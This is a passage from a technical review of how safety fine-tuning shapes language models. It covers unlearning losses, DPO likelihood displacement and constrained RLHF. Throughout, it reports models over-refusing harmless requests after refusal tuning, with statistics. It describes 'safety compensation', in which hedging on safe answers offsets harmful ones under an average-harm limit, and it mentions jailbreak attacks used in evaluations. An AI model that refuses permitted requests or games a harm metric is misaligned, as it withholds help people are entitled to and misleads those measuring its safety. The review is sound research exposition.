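| After three steps of NPO, β = 1 | 93.7% | 5.9% | 0.4% |

The first step lowers the probability of the unwanted answer by four percentage points and that of the good answer by six, although the loss does not include the good answer. Two more steps of gradient ascent lower the unwanted answer's probability by only one more point, but the good answer's by another seven. NPO reduces this side effect because its gradient has already shrunk by then, but it does not eliminate it.

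How much this matters depends on the most probable answer. If that answer is a refusal, the model refuses more often. If it is the same harmful content in different words, the first step raises the total probability of harm from 85% to 91%.

Squeezing is worst when the unwanted answer is already improbable. If the unwanted answer instead starts at 50%, with the stock reply at 40% and the good answer at 10%, the same step lowers the unwanted answer to 30% and raises the good answer slightly, to 10.9%. Training against text a model would hardly ever write therefore has little benefit and a serious drawback. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) cautions that the effect of a single step may not persist over a whole training run, especially if the run also includes text to imitate.

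### Preference losses

Preference training gives the model two answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), from which Zhang and colleagues derived NPO by dropping the preferred answer. DPO works on the gap between the two log-probabilities:

gap = ln p(preferred) − ln p(rejected)

If m is the amount by which the gap has widened since training began, the DPO loss is ln(1 + e^(−βm)). Its push fades as m grows but never stops. Ren and Sutherland compare it with two alternatives. The SLiC loss is max(0, δ − gap), so its push is constant until the gap reaches a margin δ and then stops. The IPO loss is (m − 1/(2β))², which sets a target for the gap and pushes it back if it becomes too wide.

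The next table gives each push relative to its starting strength, with the gap assumed to start at zero. β is 0.1 and δ is 5, so SLiC's margin equals IPO's target. The first row shows a plain loss of −gap for comparison.

| Loss | Gap of 0 | Gap of 5 | Gap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| SLiC | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | 1 | 0 | −3 |

The plain loss is a distance bonus. SLiC is a linear local penalty with radius δ, and DPO is a local penalty that fades out gradually. IPO behaves more like a spring, pulling toward its target from either side.

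A margin limits how far training separates the two answers, but it does not fix the probability of either. The gap widens by 5 if the preferred answer's log-probability rises by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 3. It also widens by 5 if they fall by 3 and 8 respectively, which shifts probability from both answers to other outputs. SLiC partly guards against this with an extra term that trains the model to imitate a reference answer.

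Ren and Sutherland observed such a fall with DPO. They trained small models (0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters) on answers that other models or people had written in advance. The preferred answers eventually became less probable, as did every other kind of answer they tracked, including rephrased versions. To see where the probability went, they measured the probability of the model's top choice for each next token. In one model, the total log-probability of those choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. They suggest that this shift explains why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after preference training.

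Their remedy was to train the model, before DPO, to imitate the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected answers would no longer be improbable when DPO pushed them down. This model was at first slightly worse than one trained only on the preferred answers. After four passes of DPO it was better, and its answers won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

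*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, finds that the fading of DPO's push is often too weak to prevent squeezing by itself when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one the model can already tell is wrong.

### When refusal training reduces refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers. This is harmless if the probability goes to answers that mean the same thing, but they found that the probability can also go to the opposite answer. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" over "Never" as the answer to a single request, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

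This happens because each token has a vector, and a training step raises other tokens' log-probabilities according to how well their vectors align with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. As a simplification, suppose meaning were a single number, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +0.5, which points towards "Yes". "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so the subtraction removes what the designer wanted to teach.

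Razin and colleagues then trained two models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and refusing counted as better than complying. The models already refused fairly often, so for over 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and training had to make one of them less likely. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the fall.

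The models had written these answers themselves, so they probably did not assign them especially low probabilities. Ren and Sutherland's analysis supports choosing rejected answers that the model might really give, but this is therefore not enough if the rejected and preferred answers are too similar.

To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues add up the network's hidden states over each answer, giving a vector H₊ for the preferred answer and H₋ for the rejected one. Their similarity score is

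H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

A high score means the rejected answer overlaps strongly with the preferred one. In the paper's tests, the score correctly ranked groups of training pairs by how far the probability of the preferred answers would fall, while a comparison of the wording did not. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates more than keeping all the pairs and adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers.

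This failure resembles an error in measuring distance from harm. The loss pushes the model away from the rejected refusal, but the set of harmful responses includes compliant ones, and the quickest way to move away from a refusal may be to produce one of them.

### Changing internal representations

Other methods act on the network's hidden states instead of its words. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states for unwanted text towards a random target. If h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, u a fixed random vector and c a scale, the loss is the average of

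‖h − cu‖²

This loss is zero at the target, and its gradient shrinks as h gets closer, so the model does not keep changing as it does under gradient ascent. But the target has no meaning, and *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* objects that RMU gives the model no guidance on what to write afterwards.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead penalize similarity to the original harmful representation. They run harmful text through a frozen copy of the model and through the model in training, and compare the hidden states with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The loss is

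max(0, cos(h_original, h_new))

A similarity of 0.6 between the new and old representations gives a penalty of 0.6, while a similarity of zero or below gives none. The penalty is therefore local and stops once the new representation is unrelated to the old one. Without this cut-off, training would continue until the two pointed in opposite directions, and the new representation would again depend entirely on the old one.

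A second loss, ‖h_original − h_new‖, penalizes changes to the model's hidden states on harmless text. During training, the weight on the first loss falls by half, while the weight on the second rises from zero to that same halved level. The harmless text includes ordinary conversations and requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

Zou and colleagues measured how often two models complied with harmful requests, averaged over ten tests, nine of which used attacks designed to bypass the models' safeguards. They also measured general ability on MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, and how often each model refused ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

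| | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Refused ordinary requests | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

Compliance with harmful requests fell by about 90% with almost no loss of general ability. But Llama-3 refused ordinary requests nearly three times as often, an increase of four percentage points that a designer who looked only at MT-Bench would have missed. That increase may be acceptable where the harm is severe, but most requests to a public chatbot are harmless, so it would affect far more harmless conversations than harmful ones.

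A less invasive option is to leave the model unchanged and add a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden states and, like a robot's safety filter, intervenes only when it detects harm, by stopping the answer. Zou and colleagues set the probes to refuse about as many ordinary requests as the retrained models did. Over five of the tests, Llama-3 originally complied with 32.6% of harmful requests, compared with 6.8% with the better probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The true difference between the probe and circuit breakers may be larger, since none of the attempts to bypass safeguards targeted the probe.

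When Zou and colleagues replaced the cosine loss with a version of RMU's loss, training failed to converge. They also note that RMU's scale c needs extensive tuning, whereas the cosine loss has no such setting. But the norms of the hidden states often grew much larger once the circuit breakers took effect, even though cosine similarity measures only direction.

Fan and colleagues tested how well unlearning lasts under further training. Methods that act on representations were more robust to training on an unrelated task, while methods such as NPO were more robust to training that included some of the unlearned material.

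## Why does training on refusals make models refuse harmless requests?

Refusal tuning gives the model refusals to imitate in place of harmful text, whereas training that only makes harmful text less likely doesn't determine what the model writes instead. Lu and colleagues mixed 1,000 pairs of harmful requests and refusals with 20,000 ordinary examples. They cite earlier work in which making such pairs about 5% of the training data was often enough for a model to respond safely to roughly 95% of harmful requests.

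A training step on these pairs changes weights that the network uses for every request, so it can also change answers to requests that the loss doesn't cover. This can happen even though the loss applies only to harmful requests and shrinks as the model learns to refuse them. The loss doesn't reward refusing harmless requests, and the ordinary examples reward answering.

### How a training step spreads

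Suppose the model trains on a request x with target answer y. Building on Ren and Sutherland's analysis, Lu and colleagues give the effect on another request x′ as approximately

change in ln p(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the difference between the model's prediction for x and the target. K measures how similarly the two requests' outputs depend on the network's weights, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. Only K connects the two requests, so if it is zero, training on x has no effect on x′ at this level of approximation. Lu and colleagues apply the relation to the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

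A toy model with three features shows the effect. Its refusal score is −4 plus a weight for each feature in the request, and all the weights start at zero. A score of z gives a refusal probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In this model, K is the number of features two requests share. With a learning rate of η = 1, each training step on the harmful request raises another request's score by K(1 − p), where p is the current probability of refusing the harmful request.

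| Request | Features | K with the harmful request | Refusal at the start | After three steps on the harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill my neighbour? | "How do I", "kill", human target | 3 | 2% | 87% |
| How do I kill a Python process? | "How do I", "kill" | 2 | 2% | 48% |
| How do I bake bread? | "How do I" | 1 | 2% | 12% |

Training the model to answer the process question separates it from the harmful request, whereas training on the bread question would lower both of their scores by the same amount. One step on the process question lowers its refusal rate from 48% to 26%, but also lowers the harmful request's from 87% to 72%. After nine more rounds, each with one step on the harmful request and one on the process question, the model refuses the harmful request 87% of the time and the process question 13% of the time, and most of the weight is on the human target.

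A designer could also reduce the similarity before refusal tuning. If K between the harmful request and the process question had been 1 instead of 2, the process question would have ended at 12%, like the bread question.

### Measuring over-refusal

Two benchmarks of seemingly harmful prompts recur in this research, and *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how they were built. One of them, XSTest, has 250 handwritten harmless prompts of ten types, plus 200 harmful prompts for contrast. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), XSTest's creators identified lexical overfitting, or reacting to words instead of meaning, as a primary cause of false refusals.

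OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts. To create them, a language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones that still looked harmful. Several models then filtered the results. Most of the studies below use OR-Bench's hard subset, which contains over a thousand prompts that several strong models refused.

Some of those refusals may have been correct. Zhou and colleagues asked three experts to label 150 prompts from the hard subset and 150 from OR-Bench's harmful set. In OR-Bench, 28% of the prompts the experts considered harmful were labelled safe, and 8% of those they considered safe were labelled harmful. These rates imply that the experts considered 56 of the 150 supposedly harmless prompts harmful, so a model that agreed with them on every prompt would appear to over-refuse 37% of the time. The sample is small, and Zhou and colleagues were promoting their own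 filter, but a compliance rate close to 100% on this subset is probably not a sensible goal.

XSTest is easier to check by hand, but its prompts average only about eight words, and two of the studies below used some of them for training. Both benchmarks are fixed lists of single requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) added conversations set in scenarios such as a game or an ethics course. The best of its four models fully or partly refused only 3.9% of single harmless prompts, but averaged just over 60% compliance in the conversations. Many of the conversation prompts would be harmful outside their scenario, so the conversation format is not the only thing that makes them harder.

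Results also depend on how researchers detect a refusal. Lu and colleagues scored the same answers with a keyword list and with two language models. For one method, measured compliance on OKTest, another set of harmless prompts that seem harmful, was 78%, 74% or 90%, depending on which of the three scored the answers.

### Refusal tuning on three models

Lu and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on their mixture of 21,000 examples. The tuned models responded safely to 72%, 95% and 93% of harmful prompts, respectively, but refused 27%, 34% and 21% of the harmless XSTest prompts. As training progressed, the models refused more of both the harmful prompts and the prompts that only seemed harmful.

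In the smallest model, the effect extended to ordinary requests. The probability of refusing "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" rose to about 10% in the early and middle parts of training, although the model still wrote good answers. In the two larger models, this probability fluctuated only slightly.

They also estimated K for 25 harmful and 25 seemingly harmful prompts. K between the two kinds was high and stayed fairly stable throughout training. The training examples taught the model to refuse without making it better at telling the two kinds apart.

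Their remedy is to train the model to separate harmful prompts from seemingly harmful ones before refusal tuning. This stage uses 250 seemingly harmful prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. It compares the prompts' hidden states at a middle layer, pushing a harmful and a seemingly harmful prompt apart if their cosine similarity is above 0.25 and pulling two prompts of the same kind together if it is below 0.75. It leaves other pairs alone, so the penalty on similarity is local. The stage took less than a minute of computing time.

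For comparison, they trained a version without the separation stage and included the same 250 XSTest prompts, with helpful answers, in the refusal-tuning data. OpenBookQA in the table tests general knowledge.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench answered | OKTest answered | Safe on harmful prompts | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusal tuning | 72% | 75% | 72% | 41% |
| | With XSTest examples | 69% | 76% | 77% | 41% |
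| | With separation stage | 83% | 86% | 81% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal tuning | 34% | 87% | 95% | 47% |
| | With XSTest examples | 53% | 85% | 95% | 47% |
| | With separation stage | 71% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal tuning | 59% | 89% | 93% | 45% |
| | With XSTest examples | 59% | 87% | 91% | 45% |
| | With separation stage | 85% | 92% | 91% | 39% |

The separation stage raised compliance on OR-Bench by 11 to 37 points. Safety fell by one or two points in the larger models and rose in the smallest. Scores on OpenBookQA, which tests general knowledge, fell more, by three to six points. When a language model judge compared the larger models' answers with and without the separation stage, it chose the answers with it only 46% of the time.

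Some of the additional answers may have been to harmful requests, given the doubts about OR-Bench's labels. The gains of 3 to 11 points on OKTest do not depend on those labels.

The same XSTest prompts helped much more in the separation stage than as ordinary training examples. However, they made up only about 1% of the training examples, and the separation stage also used 500 harmful prompts. Lu and colleagues measured a clear drop in K between harmful and seemingly harmful prompts after this stage. They also give a proof that separating the hidden states must lower K, but one step uses an inequality in the wrong direction, so only the measurement supports this link.

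The method was less successful when Chen and colleagues tried it on three chat models that had already received safety training. Compared with plain fine-tuning on the same kind of data, it raised compliance on OR-Bench's hard subset by three to seven points but lowered safety on one benchmark by two to seven points. On Llama-2-13B, compliance fell on the other four over-refusal benchmarks. Separation may work better before a model has learned to refuse, which is when Lu and colleagues applied it.

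### What harmful and harmless requests share

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* attributes over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. The paper calls these parts refusal triggers because training has linked them to refusing. For example, one harmful request is for a way to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Removing the harmful intent leaves the trigger, a request for a way to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely.

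To test this, the researchers wrote versions of each trigger that were progressively less like the original. Before refusal tuning, an "uncensored" version of Llama-3 refused less than 4% of them. After tuning on a mixture of refusals and ordinary examples, it refused 71% of the original triggers, 64% of those with one detail removed and 45% of those with several removed. As the similarity relation predicts, refusal declined with distance from the training requests but was still common at the largest distance tested.

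Chen and colleagues look at the training updates themselves. For a harmless request, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. One training step on harmful requests, whose average gradient is ḡ, changes m by about

η(g_refuse · ḡ − g_help · ḡ)

where g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for training the model to refuse or answer the harmless request. The step favours refusal if ḡ is more closely aligned with g_refuse than with g_help. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this was the case for seemingly harmful prompts. The gradients of different harmful requests were also very similar to each other, so their effects accumulated, while those of ordinary requests pointed in more varied directions.

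The wording of the refusals may be one reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the requests the same and changed only the answers the model learned to give. A typical refusal in their data begins with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explains why. They trained each model on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with different versions of the refusal. The last two columns show how often the models complied with the harmful requests in the MaliciousInstruct benchmark.

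| Answer paired with harmful requests | XSTest answered, Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest answered, Mistral-7B | Harmful complied, Llama | Harmful complied, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then explanation | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Explanation, then stock sentence | 60% | 60% | 4% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

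Removing the stock sentence raised compliance with harmless prompts by 32 points in Llama and 26 in Mistral, while compliance with harmful prompts rose by 4 to 6 points. On four benchmarks that included attempts to bypass the models' safeguards, safety was about the same with and without the sentence.

The stock sentence does not have to be a refusal to cause this problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before the explanations instead, Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest prompts. Using 15 different refusal sentences raised the figure to 55%, still well below the 71% for explanations alone. Repetition therefore seems to cause much of the problem.

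They also added the stock sentence only to answers to requests that contained a chosen word, such as "shoot". Compliance with harmless requests containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%, but hardly changed for "drug", "kill" and "steal". It also fell for "money", from 60% to 42%, so the effect was not entirely specific to the chosen word. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts.

These accounts are compatible. Harmful requests share refusal triggers, which contribute to K, and their answers share a stock sentence, which makes G point the same way for every harmful request. Chen and colleagues' gradients combine both effects, and their paper also notes that repetitive refusals can concentrate the updates. Kim and Kim provide the most direct evidence, because they changed only the answers. Chen and colleagues say their analysis does not establish that gradient alignment is the only cause of over-refusal.

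### Is the loss or the sense of distance at fault?

Over-refusal might come from the form of the loss, or from the model's inaccurate estimate of how far a request is from harm. If the loss were the only cause, changing it should reduce refusals of both ordinary prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* trained the uncensored Llama-3 either by having it imitate written answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own answers according to a fixed rule. The harmless training data were either about 22,000 general examples or 248 requests made from the refusal triggers. The table gives refusal rates, except in the last column, which shows how often the model did not refuse a harmful request.

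| Training | General questions | Maths problems | Database queries | OR-Bench, hard | Harmful, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 1% | 17% | 86% |
| Imitation, general examples | 57% | 96% | 99% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning, general examples | 7% | 0% | 2% | 98.5% | 8% |
| Imitation, trigger examples | 21% | 1% | 5% | 59% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning, trigger examples | 4% | 0% | 1% | 57% | 25% |

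Changing only the training method almost eliminated refusals of maths problems and database queries, but made practically no difference on OR-Bench. Changing only the data reduced refusals in every harmless category. The form of the loss therefore seems to matter most for requests far from harm, while for requests near the boundary the model needs examples that show where the boundary is.

The model trained by imitation on general examples is an extreme case. Lu and colleagues' models refused at most 66% of the same OR-Bench prompts after training on a similar mixture. Reinforcement learning uses a different loss from imitation, and it also trains the model on its own answers. An added penalty for departing from the original model may have prevented refusals of the distant requests.

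Chen and colleagues tested the effects of data, updates and representations separately. They fine-tuned chat models on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 that seem harmful but aren't. One variant took the update from each seemingly harmful example and removed any part along the ten main directions of the harmful gradients. Another added a loss that separated the hidden states of harmful and seemingly harmful requests. The table shows compliance on OR-Bench's hard subset.

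| Change | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 26% | 20% |
| New examples only | 58% | 66% | 59% |
| Examples and separated representations | 64% | 69% | 66% |
| Examples and altered updates | 66% | 72% | 70% |
| All three | 70% | 77% | 73% |

The examples produced most of the improvement in the Llama models, but in Gemma they slightly reduced compliance, and only the other changes raised it above the starting level. Safety on one benchmark stayed between 95% and 97% in all the fine-tuned versions.

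A designer can also reduce refusals by changing the request instead of the model. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly delete parts of a refused prompt to find the smallest fragment that still causes a refusal, then replace it with neutral wording. In "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", the fragment is "kill", and replacing it with "terminate" gets an answer. Across six models, this resolved an average of 86% of the refusals on XSTest and 52% on OR-Bench. The replacement doesn't change what the request means to a reader, so these refusals are hard to explain unless the model is poor at estimating how far a request is from harm. The success rate may be lower on OR-Bench partly because some of its prompts really are harmful.

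A poor sense of distance explains only part of over-refusal. The form of the target answer also affects how far refusal spreads, since Kim and Kim's stock sentence increased over-refusal without any change to the requests.

### Adding harmless examples near the boundary

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to refuse political manipulation but still answer other political questions. Training Qwen3-8B on refusals alone raised its refusal of manipulative requests from 9% to 85%. It also reduced unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks from 26% to 0.1%, although the training requests were all political. But refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%. A developer who looked only at the safety benchmarks might have considered the training a success.

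They then wrote pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless, and added about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data. The loss penalized the model for departing from its original answers to these requests. The table shows how models trained with and without them responded to 1,539 new pairs.

| | Without near-boundary examples | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 507 (32.9%) | 64 (4.2%) |
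| Harmful requests refused | 1,414 (91.9%) | 1,350 (87.7%) |

The additions prevented 443 wrongful refusals, but the model also failed to refuse 64 more harmful requests. On this test, which had equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, that tradeoff is worthwhile if failing to refuse a harmful request is less than about seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The ratio could be quite different for other subjects, since the experiment covers one topic and one model.

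The choice of harmless answers used in training also matters. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from another source with answers that the model wrote itself and a classifier checked. XSTest refusals fell from 15% to 5%, while unsafe answers increased modestly. The two sets differed in both authorship and checking, so either difference could be responsible.

The examples also have to be close to the harmful requests. When *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* removed one detail from each of its trigger examples, refusals of general questions rose from 21% to 55%. Removing several details raised them to 60%. In both cases, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse fell from 8% to about 4%.

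But close examples are also the easiest to label wrongly, and training on a harmful request labelled harmless teaches the model to answer it. Zhou and colleagues reduced these errors by having two language models reason about each prompt before scoring it. In their test of 300 prompts, this filter labelled 0.5% of the harmful prompts as safe, compared with 28% for OR-Bench's method. The filter also wrongly rejected 6% of the harmless prompts.

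## Do safety constraints and graded answers reduce over-refusal?

Refusal tuning does not account for the help a model withholds when it refuses. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores each answer separately for helpfulness and harm, and trains the model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. Refusing a harmless request lowers the helpfulness score without preventing any harm, so this objective should discourage over-refusal. But the limit applies to average harm across answers, which can reward needless caution.

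### A score for help and a score for harm

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model trains to earn a high predicted reward. A single preference mixes helpfulness with safety. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction better but a refusal is safer. Dai and colleagues therefore asked annotators to rank each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The annotators also labelled each answer harmful or harmless, using 14 categories of harm.

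The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, which gives each answer a score R. The harm rankings and the labels train a second model, which gives each answer a harm score C. Rankings determine only the differences between scores, so the labels must set the zero point. The loss includes −ln σ(C) for each harmful answer and −ln σ(−C) for each harmless one, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). These terms push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, so −C is the clearance.

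If the loss contained only these terms, σ(C) would estimate the probability that an annotator calls the answer harmful. A score of +3 would mean 95%, 0 would mean 50%, −3 would mean 5% and −6 would mean 0.2%. An average of scores would give equal weight to moving an answer from +3 to 0, which lowers the probability by 45 percentage points, and moving one from −3 to −6, which lowers it by less than five.

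Dai and colleagues originally aimed for a harm score of at most zero on every answer. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average score instead. Training maximizes the average of R − λC, where λ is a learned multiplier.

### How caution pays for harm

Suppose a model receives one risky request and one harmless request, and can answer each in two ways.

| Request | Answer | Helpfulness | Harm score |
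|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Detailed | 5 | +1 |
| Risky | Partial | 2 | −1 |
| Harmless | Full | 4 | −0.5 |
| Harmless | Heavily hedged | 3 | −3 |

The detailed and full answers together have the highest helpfulness, 9, but their average harm score is +0.25, which breaks a limit of zero. A sensible person would give the partial answer to the risky request and the full answer to the harmless one, for a total of 6. The detailed and hedged answers do better under the limit, with a total of 8. Their harm scores of +1 and −3 average −1, so the extra caution on the harmless request pays for the harmful answer. (A model that varies its answers needs to hedge only a fifth of the time to bring the average down to zero.)

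The term −λC causes this because it rewards distance from harm, raising the reward by λ for each unit of clearance even when the answer is already safe. The multiplier λ falls when the average cost is well below the limit, which shrinks the bonus. But as long as the model gains from some harmful answers and has to offset them elsewhere, λ stays above zero and the bonus remains.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method, RePO, replaces C in the penalty with max(C, 0), so a harmless answer has a penalty of zero however harmless it is. In the example, the partial answer is then best for the risky request at any penalty weight above 3, and the full answer is best for the harmless request at every weight.

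RePO trains on helpfulness (R) alone when an answer's harm score (C) is zero or below. For other answers it uses (R − λC)/(1 + λ), so a larger λ puts more weight on harm and less on helpfulness without making the whole term larger. λ can only rise, as with any limit of zero on a non-negative cost, so Peng and colleagues cap it.

To demonstrate the problem, they started from a model whose average harm score was already below the limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average score made it no safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. The helpfulness column shows the change in average reward from the starting model.

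| Model and method | Helpfulness | Average harm score | Safe by harm score | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

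With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average harm score was almost seven units inside the safe region, but 23% of its answers still scored as harmful. RePO cut that to 9%. The same harm model was used for both training and scoring, which may overstate RePO's advantage, but GPT-4 also judged its answers much safer.

RePO's penalty gives no reward for harm scores below zero, but its average harm scores were lower than Safe RLHF's, so the results do not show that it made the models less cautious. This may be because harm scores fall into two clusters, as Dai and colleagues found, so an answer that moves out of the harmful cluster tends to score well below zero. Helpfulness also rose, which makes blanket refusal unlikely. However, the main results do not include a count of refused harmless requests, so they do not show whether RePO reduces over-refusal.

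### Why later methods kept the average

Most later versions still limit average harm. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain that a limit on each answer is hard to satisfy with a neural network, because every possible answer would have to stay below it. Their method uses less memory than Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model, a harm model and the language model. They train one language model on the helpfulness rankings with direct preference optimization, then use it to provide helpfulness scores while training another on the harm rankings. On Safe RLHF's test prompts, this did better than most alternatives but not as well as Safe RLHF.

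Their proof assumes that some policy has average harm strictly below the limit. They justify this by pointing to a model that refuses harmful questions, even if it is less helpful. The constraint can therefore be met by refusing, and only the helpfulness score keeps the model from refusing too often.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed weight on max(average harm − limit, 0). This penalty averages the harm scores before taking the positive part, while RePO takes the positive part of each score before averaging. With harm scores of +1 and −3 and a limit of zero, RePO's average penalty is 0.5 and the fixed-penalty method's is zero. The fixed-penalty method therefore lets very safe answers offset harmful ones, as Safe RLHF does.

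Their harm scores lie between 0 and 1, however, which makes compensation harder. If the limit is 0.1, an answer with a score of 0 can offset only 0.1 of excess harm elsewhere, so it takes nine such answers to offset one with a score of 1. On an unbounded scale, a single answer with a low enough score could offset it.

A fixed weight also has to be large enough. If average reward can vary by at most G between policies, breaking the limit can raise it by at most G, so a weight of G/ε keeps excess harm to at most ε. Pandit and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind but choose a moderate weight by experiment.

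A model may also meet the limit on its training prompts by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) guard against this by adding a margin during training, equal to a multiple of the standard deviation of the harm scores. They then test the finished model on held-out prompts and accept it only if a statistical upper bound on its average harm is below the limit. Otherwise the procedure returns no model.

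This protects against a misleading sample, but it still lets safe answers offset harmful ones. Suppose half of a model's answers score +1 and half score −3. The standard deviation is 2, so with 4,000 test prompts the 90% upper bound on the average is about −0.96. The model passes a limit of zero, although half its answers are harmful. The margin used in training makes such uneven scores harder to accept, but the unevenness barely affects the final test.

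In 30 trials with a limit of zero, every model the procedure returned was safe by this definition. In a separate comparison with one model per setting, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12, while the high-confidence method met all five. These limits are somewhat hard to interpret because Chittepu and colleagues train their harm model only on rankings. Adding a constant to all its scores would not change the training loss, so the loss does not make zero the boundary between harmful and harmless answers.

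Two papers strengthen the guarantees in other ways. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that training converges without separate reward models. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy tried during training, not just the final one, to meet the harm limits. Neither guarantee concerns refusals of harmless requests.

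### Applying the constraint when the model answers

A developer can also apply the constraint when the model answers, without changing its weights. The model writes several candidate answers, and a selection rule picks the one with the highest R − λC. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) choose λ using a small set of prompts. They prove that average harm never rises as λ increases, so a simple search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit.

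For one Llama model, that weight was 0.6. Suppose three candidate answers have helpfulness scores of 5, 4 and 2 and harm scores of +3, −1 and −6. Subtracting 0.6 times harm from helpfulness gives totals of 3.2, 4.6 and 5.6, so the rule picks the last answer. The middle answer is also on the safe side of zero and is twice as helpful, but the rule adds 0.6 for each unit below zero. If the rule counted only positive harm scores, the totals would be 3.2, 4 and 2, and it would pick the middle answer.

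In the experiments, weights above the calibrated one reduced helpfulness for little gain in safety, according to the reward and harm models used for evaluation. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with the weight. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into a general impression of quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores from the reward and harm models. If they are right, a language model judge can fail to detect the tradeoff between helpfulness and caution that these methods are supposed to control. Safe RLHF still had the best balance of the methods they tested, so changing the model's own weights seems to achieve more than choosing among its answers.

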